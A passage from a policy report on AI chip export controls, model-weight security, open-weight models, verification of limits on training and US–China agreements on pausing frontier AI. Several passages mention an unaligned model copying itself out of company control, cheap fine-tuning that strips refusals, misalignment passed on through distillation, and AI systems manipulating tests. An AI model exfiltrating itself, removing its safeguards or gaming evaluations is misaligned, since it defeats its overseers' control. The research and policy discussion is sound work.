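In the earlier example of five independent projects, removing one lowers the risk from 41 to 34 percent. Suppose its chips go to one of the remaining four, raising that project's chance of building a dangerously capable system from 50 to 80 percent. The risk is then 39 percent, so most of the reduction is lost. If sharper rivalry instead makes all four less careful, raising u from 20 to 25 percent, the risk returns to 41 percent. A control that only delays the fifth project postpones the risk from that project but does not lower the eventual total.

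Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has long said that export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. In May 2025 he called them a failure that had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent (SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*). Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who opposes the bills, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. It compares the bills to a 1998 law that restricted exports of American satellites and led foreign manufacturers to advertise satellites without American parts.

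These figures don't show that the controls caused all of the growth. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing held it back to help domestic producers. That suggests China would have pursued its own chips anyway, and that lifting the controls now would not end that effort. Counting chips also overstates Huawei's progress, because each of its chips is less powerful than Nvidia's best. Huang's argument is strongest for finished chips. Selling them takes customers from Huawei, whereas selling lithography machines helps Huawei's suppliers, so a government could consistently allow chip sales and ban machine sales.

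Evidence that controls increase hostility is weaker. Engadget reports that Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities in H200s, which have to pass through American territory so that the US government can collect its share. That mistrust comes from the terms of a sale rather than from a ban. In the race models, greater enmity tends to raise the risk, so any hostility the controls cause counts against them, even if nobody can say by how much. The US could also offer chips as a concession in negotiations with China, but only while Chinese companies still want them.

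### How others can start near the frontier

Chip controls restrict training, but someone who obtains a model's finished weights can skip it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, as Anthropic does in principle with its bandwidth controls, copying takes about nine days and someone may notice.

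In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribing employees and compromising suppliers. They concluded that protection against the most capable states would require much more investment over several years. Many of the same defences would also hinder an unaligned model, which might try to copy itself out of a company's control.

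The remote-access rule removed the only American export control on model weights. That control had been part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. The security of model weights in the United States therefore depends mainly on the companies' own efforts and on ordinary laws against theft and espionage.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. In DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model, a medium-sized model trained on R1's answers solved 73 percent of the problems on a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning solved 47 percent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000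 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusation, even if accurate, doesn't show how much their models gained.

Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's written reasoning and closing suspicious accounts, but they still have to sell the answers that distillers train on. Distillation can also spread flaws. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a model trained on harmless-looking lists of numbers from a misaligned model picked up some of its misalignment. This happened only when both had started from the same or closely matched base models, so the danger is greater within one family of models than between rival companies' models.

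The third route, downloading an open-weight model, is legal and free. Developers publish these models' parameters for anyone to run and retrain, and they can't recall them later. Retraining can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor to retrain Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to answer almost every harmful request it had previously refused. Their result concerns misuse, but access to the parameters also lets a user give a model new goals or run it without the monitoring its developer relied on.

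### The lag of open models

Epoch's January 2026 estimate of seven months is also a rough measure of how far open models trail closed ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones were closed. In October 2025, Epoch compared open and closed models directly and found an average lag of only about three months. American open models, such as Meta's, probably explain part of the difference. Both estimates rest on benchmarks, which developers can tune their models to do well on, so the lag in practical work may be longer.

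The lag limits what leading companies can achieve by restraint, just as a single company's lead limits what it can achieve alone. If every closed developer stopped for a year while the makers of open models continued at their old pace, the pause would delay the frontier by only three to seven months. A developer that withholds a dangerous ability has a few months to help others prepare, for example by repairing the software flaws its model has found, before a model without enforceable safeguards has the same ability.

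The assumption that open models would keep improving at their old pace during a pause is pessimistic. Their developers learn by distilling frontier models and reading about methods that work, so a pause in frontier development would probably slow them too. Chip controls could slow them further. But neither is likely to stop them completely, so a pause meant to last for years would have to cover open developers as well.

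### The case for open weights

Alignment research depends heavily on open models. Outsiders can't examine or alter the computations inside a closed model, or repeat an experiment on it after the company withdraws it. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal of harmful requests depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity. The finding helps explain how safety training works and why it is so fragile, but it also gave users another way to switch refusals off.

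Open weights also keep a few companies from deciding who may use AI and on what terms. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 open letter that open models would be safer because many people could scrutinise them, and because institutions with more computing power could use open models to hold back those with less. He added that closing American models would not keep them from China, since spies can steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. This is a fair objection to relying on secrecy, but it supports better security at least as much as publication, because publishing a model gives it to everyone rather than to one thief. Zuckerberg became more cautious in 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to choose carefully what to release openly.

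Amodei has called openness a red herring and thinks a model's capability is what matters, and Anthropic keeps its own weights closed. He firmly supports chip controls, and in January 2026 he compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang takes nearly the opposite view of trade, although he told senators in December that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. In an interview recorded weeks before he resigned, he said that anyone who cares about AI safety must open a dialogue with China (Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*). Each man's position suits his business. Nvidia wants customers, Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Meta gains when rivals can't charge much for their models.

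A government can restrict some open models without banning them all. The benefits to research come largely from models well behind the frontier, whose dangers people already understand, so a regulator could require a waiting period or stricter tests before a developer publishes the most capable ones. Developers can also remove dangerous material before training. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data, and the model still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts. But filtering would not correct a model's goals, and nobody could withdraw the published weights if those goals turned out to be wrong.

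## Enforcing and verifying a limit on training

Export controls limit who owns chips but not what the owners do with them. If two rival states agreed to train no model beyond a certain amount of compute, each would need a way to verify that the other was complying. Each would also want to hide its model weights, training methods and customers' data from inspectors. A state could cheat by training at a secret site, or at a declared site while claiming that the chips there were doing other work.

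### How much hardware a forbidden run needs

Nvidia's H100 chip has the same speed as the H200, so at 40 percent of full speed it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. N such chips therefore perform C operations in

C / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds

The table applies this to 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. It assumes that each chip costs $35,000 and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

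| H100-class chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Power | Cost of the chips | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 150 megawatts | $3.5 billion | A campus with its own substation, under construction for many months |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 15 megawatts | $350 million | A large building with rows of cooling units and backup generators |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 1.5 megawatts | $35 million | Little, since the chips would fit in part of a factory or warehouse |
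| 100 | 8 years | 150 kilowatts | $3.5 million | Nothing distinctive |

Satellite images can show the size of a building, its cooling equipment and sometimes the heat it gives off, but not whether it holds AI chips or ordinary servers, let alone whether the chips are training a model. For a site with 1,000 chips, an investigator would probably learn more from purchase records and electricity bills.

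A limit of 10^25 FLOP is far below the current frontier. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, the total would be at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about 33 years to match that, so a limit near the frontier is much easier to verify than one at 10^25 FLOP.

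*AI breakout time* borrows a way of thinking about such numbers from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time is how long a state would need to get what an agreement forbids once it began to cheat. The deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. An AI agreement would need a breakout time longer than the other side takes to notice the cheating and respond. If inspectors count chips twice a year and governments need three months to act, a 290-day training run leaves almost no margin, and a 29-day run leaves none.

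The breakout time also shrinks if the stock of chips keeps growing, even while everyone obeys the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Suppose one of them hides 1 percent of its chips and its total stock doubles every year. After five years it has 32 times as many hidden chips, and a run that would have taken 290 days takes nine. Each side must therefore monitor the other more closely every year. The burden of monitoring can eventually exceed what they are willing to bear, even though neither has gained an advantage over the other.

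### The methods and how ready they are

Many later proposals build on a scheme that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023 in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is an early Google DeepMind language model). Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short number computed from a file that can later be used to confirm the file is the same one, but not to reconstruct it. Developers would keep a detailed record of every training run. Inspectors would then read the hashes on some chips and ask the owner which declared run had produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could gather a large number outside the scheme.

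Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a forbidden run uses 10,000 of a country's million registered chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip from the run. For a run on 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 to have the same chance.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer independently has a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is about 95 percent. Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

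The readiness of the main methods varies widely.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Feasible now for new chips, slower for those already sold | Misses chips that never enter it |
| On-site inspection | Feasible wherever a state admits inspectors | Covers only known sites and may expose secrets |
| Location checks | Early commercial software | Show where a chip is, not what it is doing |
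| Power and network monitoring | The sensors exist, but interpreting the readings is experimental | Training and inference can look alike |
| Re-running declared work | Research prototypes | Requires access to weights and data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Least reliable where a state punishes those who talk |
| Intelligence gathering | In use | Leaves wide margins of error and is hard to show to others |

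A registry would record each chip when it leaves the factory and each time it changes hands. Fithian thinks officials could also find most existing chips, because a company that spends $10 million on computers reports the purchase to claim a tax deduction. Tax records would work less well for finding buyers who are already breaking the law. The think tank CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, fourteen times the number needed for a 29-day training run to 10^25 FLOP. In a country with a million chips, even a count that finds 99 percent of them would miss 10,000, enough for one such run.

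A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another device cannot answer for it. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key.

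Inspectors at a declared site can compare serial numbers with the registry and seal the equipment. They can also use a power meter to work out the most computing the site could be doing, since a building that draws 15 megawatts cannot be running 100,000 H100s. During training, thousands of chips often pause together to exchange results, which can leave a pattern in their power use. But a steady load is weak evidence of training, because a busy site serving customers has one too.

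An inspector can check declared training by taking a saved copy of the model from one point in the training, repeating the next stretch and comparing the result with the developer's record. If 5 percent of the recorded stretches are false, checking 59 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent are false, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same chance. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, so the inspector has to allow some error, and a cheater could try to hide within that allowance. To protect the developer's secrets, the two sides could repeat the work on a jointly guarded cluster that reports only whether the results match, though both would have to trust the cluster's hardware.

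People who know about a forbidden project can report it even when instruments miss it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. In practice, people's decisions to report are not independent, especially under a government that threatens their families. Fewer people may also need to know about a project as AI systems do more of the work.

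Spies, intercepted messages and satellites may be the only way to find an undeclared site. Past estimates of rivals' hidden weapons were typically off by about 15 percent. If estimates of chips were similarly inaccurate, a country that owned a million could hide far more than 10,000. Intelligence is therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

### Telling inference from training

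Most of the chips in an AI company's data centres could be used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. An agreement would probably allow this. The inspectors' hardest task at a declared site may be to confirm that the chips are being used for inference and not to train a new model.

During pretraining, chips constantly exchange large updates, while inference mostly sends text. Fast cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, so a 10-gigabyte update takes 0.2 seconds. At 100 kilobytes per second, which is still enough for text, the same update takes 28 hours. A training run that needed 1,000 of these exchanges in sequence would take more than three years. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast cables or attach devices that limit the traffic.

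Reinforcement learning weakens this barrier because part of the training, generating attempts at a task, is inference. A cheater could generate the attempts on declared chips and do the rest of the training at a much smaller secret site. Inspectors could be reasonably confident that they had slowed such training if at least one of three checks were very accurate.

| Check | Level it would have to reach |
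|---|---|
| The owner proves that the declared model is using the servers' processing power or memory | More than 95 percent of the computation accounted for |
| Inspectors erase the servers' memory and reload the approved model | Every few minutes |
| Inspectors recompute a sample of the answers | Less than 0.01 percent of the output left in which to hide other data |

The figure of 95 percent assumes that a state might hide about 5 percent of its chips anyway, so gaining another 5 percent at declared sites would help it little. These levels are rough estimates, and when they first appeared, no known prototype met any of them. Existing prototypes for recomputing answers left about 1 percent of the output unaccounted for, a hundred times too much. Proof of memory use and more accurate recomputation now look feasible at short notice, but this has not been demonstrated. Even a successful check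 might delay a determined developer by only a year or so, because researchers could look for training methods that need less communication. AI systems might find such methods much faster.

A government can more easily enforce and verify a training limit on companies under its own laws. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States could begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, enforced by requiring companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers. Officials could compare the chips' activity with customers' bills and question staff under oath. A foreign inspector would have much less access to such evidence.

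### Controls built into the chip

Controls inside a chip might prevent violations that inspections would reveal only after they had begun. One design is an offline licence, a digital code from a regulator that lets a chip perform a certain number of operations. The chip stops or slows down when it has used them up. It checks the regulator's signature itself, so it needs no internet connection. If 1,000 chips each had a licence for 10^21 operations, they could together perform at most 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold. An H100 would use up such a licence in about 29 days, and its owner would have to satisfy the regulator before getting another.

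James Petrie proposed in 2024 that chipmakers could deliver a basic version as an update to the chip's internal software. Many existing chips might support it within a year, because it relies on common security features that the H100 already seems to have. Someone with physical access and expensive equipment could defeat it, although repeating the attack on thousands of chips would be harder. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stronger design for future chips. Thousands of small circuits spread across each chip would check the licence independently, so an attacker could not disable the control by altering one of them.

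A regulator could slow a chip's AI work rather than switch the chip off completely, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) looks at ways to do this. Another option is to limit a chip's high-speed communication to a small group of other chips, which would obstruct large training runs but leave many smaller uses unaffected. A simple cap on operations can't make that distinction, because it counts operations the same way whether the chip is training a model or answering a customer.

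If either the United States or China could issue the licences alone, it could approve its own violations of the limit. If every licence needed both signatures, either government could refuse to sign and so shut down the other's data centres, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. A neutral third party with a deciding vote would reduce both dangers, but it would become a valuable target for spies and hackers. States might accept such controls more readily on new chips than on the ones they already own.

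### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. People could still use existing models, so states would keep much of the economic benefit of AI. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

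A model answers a question by passing the input through its layers and multiplying it by the weights in each. Training does this too, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. The chips have to store intermediate results, alter the weights and share the changes with one another. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the paper, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations that training requires. Designers have to restrict what the chip can store, change or send, rather than its arithmetic, because the backward calculation uses largely the same kind of multiplication as the forward one.

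Holliday adds that the chips could block any model that had not passed agreed safety tests. This would help close the gap that reinforcement learning leaves, because the model that generates the attempts changes during training and so would not be on the approved list. The restriction would apply to AI systems as well as people, so a model could not use these chips to train its own successor.

The most restrictive design builds a single model's weights permanently into the silicon, and one company already makes such a chip. *Hardwired*, an article about the Toronto start-up Taalas, describes a card that contains only Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. Taalas claims the card produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published independent tests. The chip holds 8 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips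 of the same density. The chip also has some rewritable memory for small adjustments to the model, and a user could load adjustments trained elsewhere, so permanent weights don't completely fix the model's behaviour.

Such chips have little commercial appeal while developers replace their best models every few months. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Mint's English version of the article by Eichengreen and colleagues, argues that a pause would make the chips more attractive because the models would stop going out of date.

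Existing chips are harder to deal with. Under the plan, governments would find and register the vast majority of them, verify that they were not being used to train new frontier models, and phase them out as inference-only chips replaced them. Ordinary wear would remove them too slowly. If owners retired a tenth of the remaining chips each year, about 35 percent would still be in use after ten years. Scientists could keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where they would have to declare their work and conduct it openly.

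The plan largely avoids the problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* identifies. The world's total computing power could keep growing, but the stock of chips able to train a frontier model would shrink. A state that hid 1 percent of its training chips at the start would not have 32 times as many five years later, unless it had a secret factory. Secret factories would be hard to equip because very few companies make the necessary machines.

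The paper assumes that the United States and China both want a pause if each can verify that the other is pausing, but not that they trust each other. Fithian believes a determined country outside the agreement could be slowed a great deal, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than getting it to agree. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a time, which might interest China in an agreement, but the paper's ten-year plan requires both countries. So far neither government has accepted even a shorter pause.

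Eichengreen and colleagues also argue that states could sustain the agreement because they would deal with each other repeatedly. A government that cheats may gain an advantage now, but it loses the benefits of future cooperation if it is caught. This argument depends on leaders being patient, and Eichengreen and colleagues admit that American and Chinese leaders may not be. It also weakens if a government thinks one secret advance could give it a decisive lead. They add that officials would have to complete a good enough census of existing chips and monitor chip factories strictly. Regulators would also have to stop the makers of the approved models from exploiting their position, since no newcomer could train a better one.

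The plan may be weakest in its early years, because companies would need time to design and manufacture the new chips. Until then, the pause would depend on methods for monitoring the old ones, which Fithian acknowledges are still in development. He argues that inspectors would only have to detect an enormous violation, in which someone disguised the work of more than 100,000 chips for months. That is a good argument as long as advancing the frontier takes that many chips.

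The AI researcher Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, also argues that a pause should target chips. If a state bans data centres, construction may simply move across its border, whereas a rule on chip factories affects every buyer. But data centre restrictions are much easier for a single state to adopt, because no American state controls the world's chip factories.

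### What checks on hardware miss

Nobody needs a data centre to think of a better training method, and researchers can try many ideas on a few chips. When one works, a forbidden run needs less hardware. Suppose a state hides 1,000 H100s and wants to match a run that took 100,000 of them 120 days. With today's methods that would take 33 years. If it waits t years while methods become g times as efficient each year, the total time is

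t + 33 / gᵗ

years. If efficiency triples every year, the state can finish in about four years by waiting for three and then training for the fourth. At 1.8 times a year, the low end of the range estimated earlier for language models, the best it can do is nearly seven. For the pause to hold for ten years in this example, efficiency must improve by no more than about 1.4 times a year. A run ten times larger would add only about two years to the fastest case.

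Progress would probably slow during a pause, though nobody knows by how much, because researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale. Existing AI systems could still use inference-only chips to search for more efficient methods, even though they could not train their successors.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more compute when it runs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), this can bring a model trained below 10^25 FLOP to frontier-level abilities. A pause that encourages the mass production of fast inference chips would make this extra compute cheaper. Approval rules could limit which models run on those chips, but regulators would need to test each model with far more inference compute than an ordinary user could afford.

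A limit on training also does little about dangerous models that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governments would then have to focus on inference. Inference is harder to police, because someone who steals a model's weights may need only a few servers to run it.

Every enforcement policy may fail below some size of training run, because smaller runs are too hard to find. *Is a pause enforceable*, which has the same authors as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement methods, raises this possibility and introduces a comparison of eight proposals. If so, whether a pause is enforceable depends on the size of the run. A government might reliably prevent runs on 100,000 chips, have fair odds of preventing runs on 1,000 and have almost no chance of preventing runs on 20.

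Better rules can make a limit on training harder to evade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt, has considered requiring registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Someone could try to avoid this rule by spreading a training run over many small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many sites, which would make the operation much easier to detect.

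### Surveillance and abuse

The tools for verifying a training limit could also help a government watch or control people. A system that recognises forbidden training may reveal what a company's customers are doing, and a remote off-switch could be used to silence a newspaper or an opposition party that depends on AI services. An authority that licensed all the world's AI chips would have great power even if it never read anyone's data. Baker and colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

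Monitoring would reach further into private life if it had to catch smaller training runs. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for a worldwide halt and says that states could monitor all the relevant facilities with little effect on consumer hardware. That is plausible as long as dangerous training takes thousands of specialised chips. But in his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has circulated a list of possible measures that already includes tracking sales of computing power to consumers.

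More efficient training would increase the pressure to lower the threshold at which chips must be registered. If efficiency triples every year, then in three years 16 chips will be able to do what takes 432 today. To give the same protection, a threshold of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. A regulator would then have to accept less protection or begin to monitor small laboratories and perhaps people's homes. Slowing the spread of new training methods would postpone that choice but would mean restricting what researchers may publish.

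Careful design can make verification less intrusive. Location checks can confirm which country a chip is in without giving its address. A monitoring device can be designed to report only whether a site has exceeded the limit, and both sides can inspect the design for hidden functions. But the less the device reveals, the harder it is to settle a dispute when it reports a violation and the owner denies it. Inspectors would then have to enter the site and examine the work the device was meant to keep private.

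## Agreements between states

A law that stops developers at home may help a rival country overtake them. An agreement between the two countries removes that reason to race if each expects the other to comply. Whether the agreement lasts depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is and how likely each is to catch the other cheating.

### When mutual restraint is stable

Suppose two states can each race towards superintelligence or restrain their developers. The payoffs and probabilities in this example are invented. If both states restrain their developers, each gets 50. If at least one races, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, unless there is a disaster, in which case both get 0. A state that races alone always wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. In the middle column of the table, the chance of disaster is 20 percent if one state races and 40 percent if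 both do. In the right-hand column, those chances are 60 and 80 percent.

| What the states do | A state's payoff if racing is moderately dangerous | A state's payoff if racing is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 50 | 50 |
| It races and its rival restrains | 80 | 40 |
| It restrains and its rival races | 16 | 8 |
| Both race | 36 | 12 |

If racing is moderately dangerous, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 36, although each would get 50 if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise not to race would not help, because each state would gain by breaking it.

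If racing is very dangerous, a state that expects its rival to show restraint prefers to do the same, because its payoff is 50 rather than the 40 it would get by racing. A state that expects its rival to race will still race, for a payoff of 12 rather than 8. With these payoffs, mutual restraint is stable as long as each state thinks there is at least a 29 percent chance that the other will comply.

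Verification can make restraint stable even in the moderately dangerous case. Suppose a state that cheats has a chance d of being caught early enough for the other state to resume racing, and that being caught cuts the cheater's payoff from 80 to 36. Cheating is then worth 80 − 44d on average, which is less than the 50 from complying if d is above 68 percent. If other states also impose a penalty worth 20 on a cheater that is caught, d only has to be above 47 percent. Wagman (2026) sets a similar goal in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, but that cheating can be made risky and damaging enough to the cheater that compliance is the rational choice.

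The payoffs depend on what governments believe about the danger, so convincing evidence that advanced systems are unaligned could make an agreement easier to reach. Better alignment methods could have the opposite effect, which is another form of risk compensation. In this example, a state gains by breaking the agreement once the risk of racing alone falls below 50 percent.

### The MIRI draft

Four researchers at MIRI, an institute that favours an international halt, wrote the most detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, states would promise not to build superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it.

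The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states would have a reason to join, because members could use AI chips under supervision, while non-members normally couldn't buy them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but its disputed status would complicate signing a treaty alongside China. It could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

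Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to take part. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The rules for training depend on the size of the run.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or reporting |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
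| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The general ban would start at a tenth of the European compute threshold, which is at most one four-hundredth of the compute that GPT-6 Astra probably needed. People could keep using existing models, including open ones that nobody can withdraw, but developers could not retrain them on a large scale.

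Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked each one. Whenever the technical body could not be sure that chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off. Since the methods for telling inference from training are still unproven, many data centres might have to close under this clause in the first months.

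Because training keeps getting more efficient, a limit on compute alone would not stop capabilities from growing. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

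An American ban on publishing AI research would probably face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government could stop a magazine from printing information about the hydrogen bomb, because the government dropped the case in 1979. The research limits could also hinder alignment work that makes models more capable.

A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, require the offender to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, even if that state had not joined the agreement. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

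Because the council acts by consensus, China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence and the technical body's data, which both countries would receive in full. Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious.

The halt is meant to give alignment research time to succeed, and it could last for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include years of demonstrated success in that research, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored development project.

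Scher and colleagues acknowledge many weaknesses in their plan. It would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. It would also risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. A state that still had its chips might build superintelligence before others could stop it, and new training methods might need far fewer chips. Leaders who feared a secret project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

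China might sign because it would gain an equal veto and stop the United States from extending its lead. The United States would give up more, so it would probably sign only if it thought racing was very dangerous or expected to lose its lead anyway. Either might leave if it stopped trusting the inspections or thought a new training method could let it win a secret race.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

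The MIRI draft borrows heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they may use nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities. The draft would similarly let states keep using AI chips if they accept supervision.

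The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep the weapons they already had and mostly restrains countries that had none. An AI halt would have to restrain the two leading countries, whose companies earn a great deal from the work it would forbid. The nuclear treaty has also survived failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence would be too many, so their agreement, which is modeled on the treaty, would have to work better than the treaty has.

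Nuclear inspectors also benefit more from physical limits than AI inspectors would. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a considerably larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and a discovery is unlikely to reduce either amount to a few grams. A new training method could sharply reduce the number of chips needed for a prohibited training run, and a developer could copy the resulting model in hours.

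### Weaker designs

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would not limit the speed of development until agreed warning signs appeared. The signs could include AI systems doing much more AI research on their own, growing attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. Specified kinds of development would then slow or stop before the dangerous capability arrived. Both governments could sign without agreeing on censorship, surveillance or military AI, because neither benefits from losing control of its systems.

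The agreement would require little of either country until a warning sign appeared, which makes it easier to sign but harder to keep. The leading country would probably see the sign first. If the United States were leading and only the leader had to stop, China would catch up. If both had to stop, China would have to hold back its developers because of an American system it might know little about. Either government would also be most tempted to leave when a powerful new capability seemed close.

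Other proposals focus on how to get China to sign. In the essay *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

In the moderately dangerous case, a penalty of more than 30 would make restraint China's better choice whatever the United States did. But a penalty that fell only on China would leave the United States with a reason to race, since racing against a restrained rival is worth 80. China would therefore need a way to detect and punish American cheating. If the penalty took the form of tariffs or tighter chip controls, it could also disrupt a trade truce that runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,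 tech disputes linger*.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations proposes loosening chip controls on China in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. China would have a clear reason to sign the pact but less reason to stay in it once it had the chips, so the United States would do better to release them in stages. The consultant Paul Triolo warns that publicly portraying Chinese progress as dependent on theft and loopholes will make technical talks on safety harder.

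Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, even without a treaty. Each state would know that if it came close to dominating the others, its rivals would disable its AI project, by hacking if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

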